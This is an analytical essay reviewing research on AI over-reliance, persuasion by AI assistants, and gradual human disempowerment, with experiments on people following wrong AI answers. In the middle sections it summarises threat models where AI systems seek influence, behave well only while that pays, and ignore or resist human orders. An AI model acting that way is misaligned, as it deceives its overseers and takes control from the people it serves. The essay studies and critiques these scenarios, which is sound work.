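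Chatbots already adjust to each reply, and recommendation algorithms have long learned from what people click on, but a worn assistant can observe more and choose when to speak. Someone typing to a chatbot decides what to tell it and when to ask, so it gets information about her argument with her sister only if she mentions it. A worn assistant picks up the argument as it happens and can comment while she is still angry. It can also recommend a product while she is holding a competitor's, then observe whether she takes the advice instead of relying on her to report the result. For purchases, this would solve much of the measurement problem that Barnes raised. It would help less with beliefs, because a camera can't show whether someone has changed her mind about immigration.

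The scenario also extends control over information beyond the screen. A person who distrusts her assistant's summary of a report can read the report, but she can't replay a dinner conversation to check the assistant's account unless the device recorded it. Rosenberg gives no evidence that the whispering would work or that people would tolerate it, and many might stop wearing the earbuds after hearing a sponsored remark.

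He would prohibit AI agents from using such feedback loops to talk people into anything they haven't explicitly asked for help with. Even if they had asked, the agent would need their separate consent and could legally influence them this way only for medical, health and educational purposes. An agent would also have to tell the user whenever it spoke for a sponsor, though he would rather ban conversational advertising altogether. The disclosure rule would cover the virtual partner's paid mention of a restaurant, but it would do less if a restaurant paid to have its competitors left out, because there would be no sponsored remark to disclose.

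## The case that institutions will stop needing people

People could lose influence even if they could still check AI and nobody used it to manipulate them. A factory worker may understand exactly what is happening to her job, but she has no leverage if the factory can run without her.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply this idea to whole societies. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people to run. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy. They also have influence because someone has to do the work, pay the taxes and carry out the orders. This unplanned influence may matter more than votes do, and it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. If AI replaced people in most of these roles, people would lose both kinds of influence.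 This could happen through companies, officials and customers each choosing AI because it was cheaper or better, without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or a plot by machines.

### What people supply now

People supply the economy's labour and most of its demand. About 60% of US gross domestic product (GDP) goes to workers, a share that has hardly changed in a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP. A customer can buy coffee because farmers, baristas and many others are paid to get it to her, and she can afford it because she is paid for her own work. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to more complex ones. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could take over those too. Strikes would then have little force, because employers could carry on without the strikers. Boycotts would also matter less, because customers would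 have less money to withhold.

Some of this could happen before AI can do the work. Students who expect AI to take over a profession have less reason to train for it, and employers have less reason to train them. The resulting shortage of skilled people strengthens the case for using AI.

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" to mean beliefs, values and habits as well as art and media, and they treat it as evolving through competition between ideas. So far, ideas have needed human minds to spread, so an ideology that ruins every community that adopts it tends to disappear along with them. Ideologies can still do their followers great harm, but this has put a rough limit on the damage. AI can already write songs and essays, and AI systems might one day exchange ideas largely among themselves. An ideology that spread this way could survive even if it was disastrous for people.

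Their example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Some models from other companies now fall into a similar character after a few lines of prompting. The researchers acknowledge that Sydney did little harm. It is also a weak example because it depended on people to spread it, and they did so because they found it fascinating, as with any other fad. An idea that circulates only among machines can't hurt anyone unless the machines control something people need, so most of the damage would have to come through the economy or the state.

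States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that lives off its citizens' work has a reason to educate them. Even a dictator has to keep his security forces content, because soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Officials and judges use discretion in applying the law, and as a last resort, people can revolt. Taxes on AI-run firms could replace taxes on citizens' work, surveillance and autonomous weapons could replace much of the police and army, and AI could draft laws and decide cases. A government with these tools would need much less cooperation from its citizens, and it might detect a protest early enough to prevent it. This is the most worrying part of the argument, because a state that doesn't need its people could also take away their votes and property.

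### A state that stops living off wages

A government's reasons to listen to its citizens could change if its sources of revenue change. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state raises 100 a year, 80 from taxes on wages and 20 from taxes on AI-run firms. Some years later, AI does most of the work, and the state raises 10 from wages and 90 from the firms.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from taxes on wages | 80 | 10 |
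| Revenue from taxes on AI-run firms | 20 | 90 |
| Net gain from a school programme that costs 4 and raises wages by 10% | +4 | −3 |
| Loss if citizens cut wage revenue by half | 40 | 5 |
| Loss if firms move half their business abroad | 10 | 45 |

Before the change, the school programme brings in an extra 8 in tax, so even a finance minister who cared only about money would pay for it. Afterwards it brings in 1, so the same minister would cancel it.

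Suppose citizens demand something that would cost the state 15, and threaten a strike that would cut wage revenue by half. At first the strike would cost the state 40, so giving in is cheaper. Later it would cost only 5, so the government can wait for it to end. Firms, meanwhile, gain bargaining power. If they demand a favour that costs 15 and threaten to move half their business abroad, the government can refuse at first, when it would lose 10, but not later, when it would lose 45.

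The example leaves out elections, and a minister who closes schools may lose office even if the budget is healthy. The example also holds total revenue fixed, although AI would presumably make the state richer. If revenue tripled and the later split stayed the same, the programme would bring in 3 and still lose money, but it would take up little more than 1% of the budget instead of 4%. A government that wanted to educate its citizens could do so more easily, but one that didn't want to would have less reason to do it.

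Drago and Laine (2025) build their argument in *The Intelligence Curse* on this incentive, comparing AI to oil. Countries with abundant natural resources tend to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. One explanation is that rulers who get their money from natural resources don't need to develop a population they can tax. They expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because oil runs out, which gives rulers a long-term reason to develop other industries, and because an oil state still needs people to staff its army and ministries.

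Their own figures suggest that the source of revenue matters less than this argument implies. Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo about a third from mining. Norway is one of the world's wealthiest countries, while almost three-quarters of Congolese people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Oman and Equatorial Guinea, both autocracies, had similar resource income per person. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109.

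Drago and Laine credit Norway's success to the strong democracy it had before it found oil. For Oman, they cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who argue that some autocrats build welfare states because they fear a revolt. AI surveillance and cheap drones could remove that fear, which would leave democracy as the main protection. Drago and Laine cite a study that found most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but fairly democratic countries did not. They think few countries could rely on this protection, because few are as well governed as Norway.

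Drago and Laine also differ from Kulveit and colleagues on who ends up with power. In *The Intelligence Curse*, they argue that whoever owns a lot of capital when AI takes over the work will gain a permanent advantage over everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues think power might pass to the AI systems, leaving even the owners of capital with little of it. They cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs.

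### Why the checks might fail together

If the economy alone stopped needing people, voters could still tax AI companies and customers could still shun them. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that these checks would hold, because companies can also use their money to influence government policy and public attitudes, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Companies that grew rich by replacing workers could do the same, then profit further from the policies they won.

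Repairing one system can also put more strain on another. If the state taxed AI firms and paid every citizen an income, the payments would replace lost wages, but the people who used to fund the government would now depend on it. The government could then withhold almost everything from citizens, who would have little to withhold in return. State control of AI-made media might protect people from harmful ideas, but it would also give officials power over what people read. Giving voters more direct power would restrain officials, but it would leave the state more exposed to AI's effects on culture.

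This is a good reason not to treat a basic income as a complete solution, but it isn't a reason to oppose one. Many pensioners already live on state payments, and politicians treat them carefully because they vote. It is unclear whether votes would still protect people who had nothing else to bargain with.

### Richer but with less influence

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may live as well as before or better, but their share of influence shrinks. Suppose an economy produces 100 and people decide how to spend 70 of it. The economy then grows tenfold, and they decide how to spend 140 of the 1,000. They have twice as much to spend, but their share has fallen from 70% to 14%.

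Politics could change in a similar way. Crime might fall and public services improve. Elections would continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI which laws to pass and how to write them. The paper compares what could happen to human culture with the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider distribution than before but whose cultures are marginal within modern states.

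In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet their basic needs. This could happen if data centres and people compete for scarce land and energy. If an AI-run firm can earn more from a field than a farmer can, it will outbid him, and food will become more expensive even as the economy booms. People whose income rose from 70 to 140 would still be worse off if prices more than doubled. A government that still answered to voters could reserve farmland or ration energy, so this outcome also requires political checks to fail.

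Kulveit and colleagues consider even relative disempowerment an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct resources toward the goals it chose. This view is a value judgement as well as a prediction. Someone who never had much say over the economy might gladly accept a smaller share of influence in exchange for twice the income.

### Bad measurements and accumulated damage

Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, describes a similar loss of control with a different cause. Machine learning works best on goals that are easy to measure. It is easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and easier to raise a company's profits than to make its products more useful. As AI got better at meeting the measurable goals, police forces might suppress complaints and companies might manipulate their customers. People would fix the worst cases for a while, but eventually they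 would need AI for the fixes too, and that AI would also pursue something easy to measure. There might never be a time when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. People might still have jobs and pay taxes, but they would lose influence because human reasoning couldn't compete with what the machines had learned by trial and error.

The second half of *What failure looks like* describes a more violent scenario. Training might produce AI systems that seek influence and behave well only while good behavior gains them more influence. Society might eventually become so automated that it could not recover if many systems failed at once. The systems would then have less reason to cooperate, and might stop cooperating during a war or a serious cyberattack. They could also stop without an obvious disaster. For example, a military leader might give an order and find that the automated army ignores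 it. Christiano assumes that developers have failed to make AI do what people intend, whereas in *Gradual Disempowerment* each system may do exactly what its owner asked.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, worries more about institutions breaking down than about institutions running smoothly without people. She contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent machine, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller harms weaken society until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor.

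Her scenario is set in 2040. Fakes and misinformation have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals hijack household devices and use them to attack power grids, and mass surveillance has spread through democracies as well as dictatorships. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. These harms are worse in combination. A blackout, for example, does more damage if people no longer believe official instructions. Job losses matter in this scenario because they make society fragile, whereas Kulveit and colleagues focus on workers' loss of bargaining power.

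### What would make the loss permanent

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define permanent disempowerment as humanity having lost meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course, with no realistic means of regaining it. People can have meaningful influence without supervising every decision or understanding every machine, as long as their institutions let them shape important goals, challenge decisions and change the rules for AI. The paper also distinguishes the influence people have at a given time from the probability that they will keep or regain it. An occupied country, for instance, may have little control over its own affairs but a good chance of becoming independent.

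Dependence alone doesn't meet these conditions. A modern city can't do without electricity, but its government can still fine the power company, cap its prices or transfer the grid to another operator. People who depend on an AI system may also be able to replace the supplier, change the system's instructions or overrule it. The loss of control would be permanent only if all of these remedies failed and kept failing. If people had a 2% chance of regaining control each year, and the years were independent, they would have about an 87% chance of doing so within a century. Anyone who claims the loss would be permanent therefore has to explain why the annual chance would fall almost to zero.

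In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano argued that once people had delegated the world's work to something like 100 billion AI workers, they would have no alternative, and the AI workers could stop them from reversing the change. Lacking an alternative would only make people dependent on the AI workers, so the argument rests on the AI workers resisting. Christiano would have to show that influence-seeking would be common and hard to remove, because any systems that stayed loyal could help people regain control. In 2019 he thought it very plausible that training would produce influence-seeking behaviour by default, but said he didn't know how often.

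Kasirzadeh has to explain why survivors of a collapse could not rebuild. If the grid failed and the data centres shut down, employers and governments would need farmers, clerks and soldiers again, and people would regain some of the leverage they had lost to AI. A collapse could still be irreversible, for example if too much knowledge disappeared, but Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a severe or long collapse is not necessarily irreversible. They also classify irreversible collapse separately from disempowerment.

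In the future that Drago and Laine describe, a few people still have a great deal of influence. It is unclear whether this would count as the disempowerment of humanity, because Sienicki and Sienicki don't say how influence must be distributed. Everyone else's loss would be permanent only if no later owner decided to share power and no faction of owners needed popular support against another. Drago and Laine note that large reductions in inequality have come from total war, revolution, state collapse and pandemics, and almost never from deliberate political choice. That makes voluntary sharing unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a conflict in which some owners need ordinary people's support.

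Kulveit and colleagues accept that AI systems may do as they are told, so they have to explain why people who still hold the votes and public offices would not give the systems different instructions. Their best answer is competition between countries. A country that restrains AI may fall behind one that doesn't, so the most powerful economies could be the ones where people have the least influence. They propose taxing AI revenue and requiring human oversight of critical decisions, but they expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the incentive to get around a limit grows with the value lost to it.

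Competition explains why it would be hard to change course, but not why it would remain impossible. Rival states have sometimes agreed to limit their weapons, and the pressure would ease if one alliance got far enough ahead. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop gradual disempowerment, but the lack of a plan in 2025 doesn't mean that none will exist later. Their argument depends on there being a threshold beyond which votes, laws and treaties would no longer work, and they list finding such thresholds as an open research question.

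## The case that people and institutions will adjust

In all three cases so far, a process gets worse because nobody stops it. The user who checks less never retrains, the politician never learns where her reports came from, and voters never take back the influence they are losing. Optimists expect people to notice such problems and respond, as they have with earlier machines.

### Matching trust to the machine

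In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley traced over-reliance to causes that designers and managers can change. People monitor a machine badly when they have too much else to do, or when its displays don't make clear what it is doing. They often ignore a machine because of false alarms, which are common when its designers forget how rare the danger is. If fires break out on one day in 1,000, and a detector catches all of them but also gives a false alarm on one day in 100, then about ten alarms in eleven are false. It is understandable that people ignore such a detector. Parasuraman and Riley also criticised "automation abuse", in which managers automate tasks without considering what this leaves people to do, as happened with Bainbridge's operators.

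Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), explain relying on a machine too much or too little as a mismatch between trust and what the machine can do. Calibration is how well the two match. Resolution is how much trust rises and falls with capability, and specificity is whether trust is tied to particular functions and times. Suppose an assistant is right 95% of the time about recipes and 65% of the time about tax. Someone who asks about both equally often and always expects 80% accuracy is well calibrated on average, but she will check too many recipes and too few tax answers.

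The reviewed experiments suggest that trust responds to evidence. Operators trusted an automatic controller less after a fault, and their trust recovered gradually if the fault was temporary. They kept trusting similar controllers that worked independently of the faulty one. An equation in which the effect of a fault fades over time explained 60% to 86% of the variation in how much operators relied on the automation. In another experiment, ten minutes of monitoring by hand made people substantially better at catching later failures, which fits Bainbridge's advice about practice.

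Lee and See tell designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust". They recommend that a machine show its past performance and the situations in which it does badly. They also suggest that a simpler, less capable machine may sometimes be better, if people can understand it well enough to know when to overrule it. A company that sells chatbots on their capabilities has little reason to choose a less capable one.

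Ibrahim and colleagues apply the same thinking to chatbots. Human raters often prefer confident answers whether or not they are correct, so training on their ratings makes models sound certain. Developers could instead reward answers that express uncertainty. They could also add an extra click before an important decision, remove the typing indicators that make a chatbot seem human, and publish plain summaries of how well it performs different tasks. To test whether these changes help, researchers could plot how often people follow a system against how often it is right, and track whether its early suggestions anchor people's later decisions. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that regulators need these measurements too, because they can't enforce a rule against over-reliance without knowing where it occurs.

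### Four hundred simulated users

Most of this research concerns one person and one machine, but people also copy their colleagues. Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, simulates 400 users, or agents, over 100 rounds. In each round an agent can solve a task alone, accept the AI's answer unchecked, or check it. A right answer scores 1, a partly right one ½ and a wrong one 0. The agent estimates the value of each option:

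- Alone: *p* − effort
- Accept: trust − cost of use
- Check: P(right) + ½(1 + *m*) × P(partly right) + *e* × *p* × P(wrong) − cost of use − cost of checking

Here *p* is her chance of solving the task herself, and trust is the score she expects from the AI. When she checks the AI's answer, *m* is her chance of completing a partly right one and *e* is her chance of spotting a wrong one, which she must then replace with her own. She chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(10 × value), so she usually picks the best one.

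After each task she updates her beliefs about the AI. If she checked, she learns whether the answer was right and gives that evidence more weight. If she didn't, she learns less, and what she learns is biased towards optimism. She can also learn from her neighbours in a network. The model can also include "social proof", which raises the value of accepting an answer unchecked by *s* times the share of neighbours who did so in the last round.

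An example with invented values shows how strong this can be. Suppose accepting is worth 0.70 to everyone, checking 0.65 and working alone 0.50. Without social proof, 57% accept and 35% check. If *s* is 0.3, the 57% who accept add 0.17 to the value of accepting, so in the next round 88% accept and 10% check. A round later, 4% check, even though the AI and people's opinions of it haven't changed.

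Biswas measures over-reliance as the average points lost per task through unchecked answers. This measure isn't comparable with the share of wrong answers that people follow, and even an agent who makes the best possible choices will lose some points this way. The loss was about 0.02 on the easiest tasks, while on the hardest it was 0.38 with a poor AI and 0.16 with a good one.

Learning from neighbours made agents agree but barely changed how much they over-relied. If two agents with trust levels of 0.9 and 0.3 both move to 0.6, they agree, but their average trust is the same. With a poor AI and hard tasks, the loss stayed between 0.30 and 0.31 whether or not a few agents had most of the connections. Well-connected agents mattered only when others adopted their opinions directly instead of learning from their results. When the best-connected agents started out distrustful, the loss fell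 from 0.299 to 0.272.

Social proof had a much larger effect. As *s* rose from 0 to 0.6, the share of agents who checked fell from 29% to 0.2%, and the loss rose from 0.30 to 0.52. The decline was smooth, and populations reached the same outcome whether they started with high or low trust. This suggests that a population that has stopped checking would start again if the social pressure went away. However, the paper describes no rule by which agents who stop checking get worse at it, so the model leaves out the main reason to fear that they couldn't start again.

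Biswas then tried to reverse the collapse, starting from an *s* of 0.3, at which only 4% of agents checked. Letting agents see their neighbours checking raised the share to 100%, while weakening social proof by 40% raised it to 17% and reducing the effort of checking by three-quarters raised it to only 12%. Biswas concludes that changing what people see others do works better than making checking easier. The comparison is not quite fair, because visible checking had a strength of 1.0, more than three times that of social proof, and weaker visible checking gave only a partial recovery. Biswas's sensitivity analysis also found that, with a poor AI and hard tasks, the effort of checking affected over-reliance more than any other factor tested.

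The model shows which mechanisms are sufficient to make a population stop checking, or start again, but it can't show which operate in real offices. Biswas offers the results as hypotheses for field experiments.

### Strikes, riots and expectations

Biswas's agents can stop checking, but they can't strike, sue or vote. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) similarly argues that the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues count only feedback that makes the risk worse, and so describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without much opposition. Earlier technologies met plenty of opposition. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and rioters destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, writers' unions have gone on strike for rules on AI. Psychologists have also found that people who feel somebody is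 taking away a freedom often try to restore it, a response called reactance.

Jedlička's main idea is the "social singularity", the point at which people's expectations of very powerful AI change society enough to redirect the technology, possibly before that AI exists. This is his best argument, because timing matters so much in the scenarios he criticises. A strike loses most of its force once the state no longer depends on wages for revenue, but workers who expect this and strike earlier may still win.

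Jedlička overstates the scenarios' neglect of opposition. Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, boycotts, votes and revolts, and explain why each might lose its force. Jedlička's examples show that people resist, but not that resistance works. He concedes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades. He also warns against survivorship bias, since only societies that escaped earlier technological traps have survived to feel confident about the next one.

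His point about differences between countries is stronger. The European Union, China and the United States already regulate AI differently, so they may not all lose the same things at the same time. A country that kept more people in charge could show others that this is possible, although Kulveit and colleagues would expect that country to fall behind economically.

### Decades to adapt

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people will have time to organise opposition. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they describe a future in which people and organisations keep control of AI, and controlling it becomes a growing part of people's jobs. They regard this as the median outcome and don't claim to be certain of it. In his slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades. A later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI risks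 require extraordinary government intervention*, describes "speed limits" that slow the economic effects of new capabilities, because companies must build products, reorganise work and deal with regulation.

Their main recommendation is resilience, which means spreading defences across society so that it can cope with surprises, rather than relying on one chokepoint such as keeping powerful AI out of the wrong hands. Over-reliance is a very diffuse risk, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) they write that they should have been clearer that resilience also matters for more diffuse risks.

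*AI is Not Normal Technology* counters that gradual effects don't make AI continuous with past technologies. That seems right, and it matters here because gradual disempowerment would also be slow. Slow change gives people time to respond, but they also need a reason to respond and the power to do so.

The speed limits also apply unevenly. A hospital needs approvals and new procedures before it can let AI make diagnoses, but anyone with a phone can ask a chatbot for advice about their marriage. If most jobs come to consist of controlling AI, many more people will, like Bainbridge's operators, be responsible for work they rarely do themselves.

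### Otto's notebook

Some philosophers doubt that depending on a tool is a loss. In "The Extended Mind" (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down whatever he needs to remember. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in his notebook, while his counterpart Inga remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook plays the same role for Otto as memory does for Inga, so it is part of his mind. On this view, people have always thought with the help of tools, and a fair test of someone who uses a chatbot would let her use it, just as a fair test of Otto's memory would let him use his notebook.

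The argument is a good reason not to treat every lost skill as a harm. But one of Clark and Chalmers's conditions for counting the notebook as part of Otto's mind was that he automatically accepts what he reads in it. Over-reliance researchers worry about people doing the same with chatbots. Automatic acceptance is fairly safe for Otto because he wrote the entries himself, after deciding that they were true. A chatbot's user didn't write its answers, and the company that runs it can change them overnight.

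Ibrahim and colleagues similarly distinguish chatbots from calculators. Losing speed at mental arithmetic matters little, because calculators are very reliable, arithmetic is a narrow skill and the stakes are usually low. Language models are less reliable, and people use them for reasoning, writing and judgement, skills they also need to evaluate everything else. As models improve, the difference in reliability will shrink, but the difference in breadth won't, and it may grow because people will hand over more kinds of work.

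### AI that helps people check

AI could also make checking claims easier. Forethought, a research organisation, proposes tools that would trace a claim to its origin, show how often a speaker has been right, and highlight language that persuades without informing. Other tools would offer forecasts or warn users before they do something they might regret. Developers could test AI systems for honesty and publish the results, which would put pressure on their competitors.

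Such tools would lower the cost of a check and raise the chance that it finds an error. Under the checking rule, checking the 98% system saved 1 and cost 2, so a tool that cut the cost to 0.5 would make checking worthwhile again. For the novice with the 90% system, raising her chance of finding an error from 0.1 to 0.4 would raise the saving from 1 to 4. The politician with six reports of her adviser's disloyalty would gain even more, because a tool that traced all six to the same AI should lower her estimate of the chance that the adviser is disloyal from 98% to 4% or less.

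Forethought doesn't assume that this will happen. Early choices could compound in either direction, because people with good tools can recognise and build better ones, while people with bad tools may not realise how bad they are. People might keep using a flawed early tool because they already trust it, or unknowingly adopt one that doesn't track the truth. A commenter on the essay thought that AI would mainly contribute a huge amount of clerical checking, but that most of the work may be getting people to want accurate beliefs at all. That seems at least as hard as building the tools, since someone who enjoys her assistant's flattery is unlikely to install a second one that points it out.

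### Errors that nobody sees

People who worry about over-reliance can accept much of this and still reply that people correct an error only if they notice it in time to act and can trace its cause. Lee and See's own account of trust gives this reply some support, because people monitor a machine less when they trust it highly, so their trust can keep growing even though the machine occasionally fails. Biswas's agents learn the truth about the AI only when they check, and Biswas expects a real decline in checking to be gradual and hard to notice. Ibrahim and colleagues add that the effects of advice may take weeks to appear, and that after a long conversation it is hard to say which part of it influenced the user. Jedlička gives the example of fossil fuels, whose effect on the climate became clear only after economies depended on them.

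Several of the harms discussed so far differ in these respects. The entries in the table are judgements, not measurements.

| Harm | Can people see it? | How soon? | Can they trace it to AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A court brief cites invented cases | Yes | Days or weeks | Yes |
| An office stops checking AI's work | Only if someone tests it | Months or years | Partly |
| A profession trains too few juniors | Yes | Years or decades | Partly |
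| Workers lose bargaining power | Yes | Years | Mostly |
| An assistant leaves out unwelcome studies | Rarely | Perhaps never | Only by comparing answers |
| A companion shifts its user's politics | Rarely | Perhaps never | Hardly ever |

The optimistic case is convincing for the court brief and for similar mistakes that hurt an identifiable person who can complain. Judges can punish the lawyers, and other lawyers will hear about it. The case is also convincing for the careless office if someone plants errors and counts how many the staff catch. An employer can do this cheaply, and a drop in the share caught would reveal the problem before a real error did.

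Seeing the problem is not enough for the legal profession or the workers to adjust. Each law firm would rather leave the training to its competitors, so a professional body or a government would have to correct the problem. Workers can see that they are losing their jobs, but they have to act early.

The case is weakest for steering. If an assistant leaves out unwelcome studies, the user has no error to find, and later events may never show her that she was misled. An outside researcher could ask several assistants the same question and compare the studies they mention. That would catch a bias that affects every user, but it would miss one that a companion shows to a single user after months of private conversation.

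## Do people notice when AI is wrong?

The optimists' case depends on people noticing AI's mistakes. Researchers have tested whether they do by planting wrong answers in an AI system's output and counting how many people accept them.

### The "cognitive surrender" experiments

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

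Most participants could open a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation each time. Participants didn't have to open it or accept its answer.

The first experiment took place in a university laboratory with 359 people. The 121 who had no chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. The others solved 71.0% when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong.

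The press has reported two figures for how often people followed a chatbot's wrong answers. Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, gives about 80%, while Slashdot's *'Cognitive Surrender' Leads AI Users To Abandon Logical Thinking, Research Finds* quotes 73.2% from Ars Technica. Both figures count only the puzzles on which a participant opened the chatbot and it was wrong. Dolan mentions this condition, but the Slashdot passage reads as though the figure covered all of the more than 9,500 trials. The 80% comes from the first experiment alone, while the 73.2% pools all the experiments, including people who were under time pressure or were paid for right answers. In the pooled data, people rejected the wrong answer and solved the puzzle in 19.7% of cases, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong in 7.1%.

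Neither figure shows how much harm the wrong answers did. In the first experiment, when the chatbot was wrong, people opened it on 52.8% of the puzzles and followed it on about 42%. They would have got many of those wrong anyway, because people without a chatbot missed 54% of the puzzles, and the chatbot's error was the one most likely to occur to them. A better measure of the harm is the drop in accuracy, from 45.8% without a chatbot to 31.5% when the chatbot was wrong. Assuming the chatbot had no effect unless people opened it, the whole drop comes from the puzzles on which they did, which means about 27 fewer correct answers for every 100 of those puzzles.

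The chatbot's right answers helped people more than its wrong answers hurt them. It was wrong about half the time, yet people who had it solved about 51% of the puzzles, five points more than people who didn't. They would have done as well as people without it if it had been right only 36% of the time and they had used it the same way. Someone who does badly enough alone can therefore follow four in five of the AI's wrong answers and still benefit from using it, but someone who gets 95% right alone would do much worse by following it as often.

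Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. But they inferred the lack of scrutiny from the wrong answers, so a participant who worked through a puzzle and found the chatbot's explanation convincing would also count. Participants did use some judgement, since they followed 92.7% of the right answers they saw and 79.8% of the wrong ones. People who trusted AI more followed more of the wrong answers, and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer.

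The second experiment gave about half of its 485 participants only 30 seconds for each puzzle. In the pooled results, time pressure lowered accuracy by 11 to 14 percentage points whether the chatbot was right, wrong or absent. It didn't clearly make people less selective about which of the chatbot's answers they followed. Participants in a hurry solved 33% of puzzles without the chatbot, while those who used it often solved 71% when it was right. The frequent users chose to use it, so they may have differed from the others in other ways.

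### Giving up on "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) measured whether people admitted that they had no answer, which the puzzle experiments didn't. Its 3,132 participants were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. In one experiment with 310 people, those without AI declined 44% of the questions and those who could consult it declined 3%.

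The study attracted attention in July 2026. OECD's *AI Advice Reduces Human Judgment and Accuracy, Increases Overconfidence* is an AI-generated summary in a public database of AI incidents. It reports the fall from 44% to 3% and a fall in accuracy from 27% to 9%, but omits that the researchers designed the questions to make the AI fail. They asked about details that people rarely write about online, because a model trained mostly on text would probably invent an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost every question wrong.

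The 9% therefore doesn't estimate the harm from a typical system. If nearly all the advice is wrong and most people take it, accuracy has to fall sharply. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three got the one about a character's car wrong but often got the others right. People using one of those models might well have scored higher than people with no AI. The two falls also come from different people. The fall from 44% to 3% comes from an experiment that didn't score accuracy, and the accuracy figures pool the groups with no money at stake in three later experiments.

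The design does isolate the effect of having an answer available. The effect was about as large when the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines, and the share of questions people declined to answer fell from 35% to 1%. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the tool was nearly always wrong. But the participants didn't know that, and nobody told them that these questions were different from the ones chatbots usually get right. Someone whose chatbot is usually right about film trivia has a reason to believe it about a football shirt. The researchers haven't tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" as readily when the AI is usually right. If they did, it would often be an improvement, because they would have a good answer.

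Some experiments paid people 10 cents for a right answer, took away 10 cents for a wrong one and left the total unchanged for "I don't know". When every question included a reminder of these terms, people without AI answered "I don't know" to 41% of the questions, and people with AI did so for 8%. Under those terms, the average person with AI would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions, and the average person without it about 3 cents.

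### Doctors who follow AI and doctors who ignore it

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of whether errors in AI suggestions affect doctors' diagnostic reasoning. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o, which gave one group sound suggestions and the other group suggestions with serious errors inserted. About 70% of each group consulted it, and the group given flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

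*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category for how suspicious it looked, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologist's experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
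|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. The gaps in the table combine the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones, so they overstate how much wrong suggestions hurt accuracy compared with reading images without AI. A hospital would also be unlikely to keep using a product that was wrong on 30% of images.

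Other radiologists have made the opposite mistake. In *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them* (Krass, 2025), Alex Moehring, who studies how people work with AI, describes an experiment with more than 225 radiologists and an AI tool that read chest X-rays. The tool alone was more accurate than about three-quarters of the radiologists, but seeing its assessments didn't improve their accuracy on average. They became more accurate when its assessments were confident and less accurate when they were uncertain.

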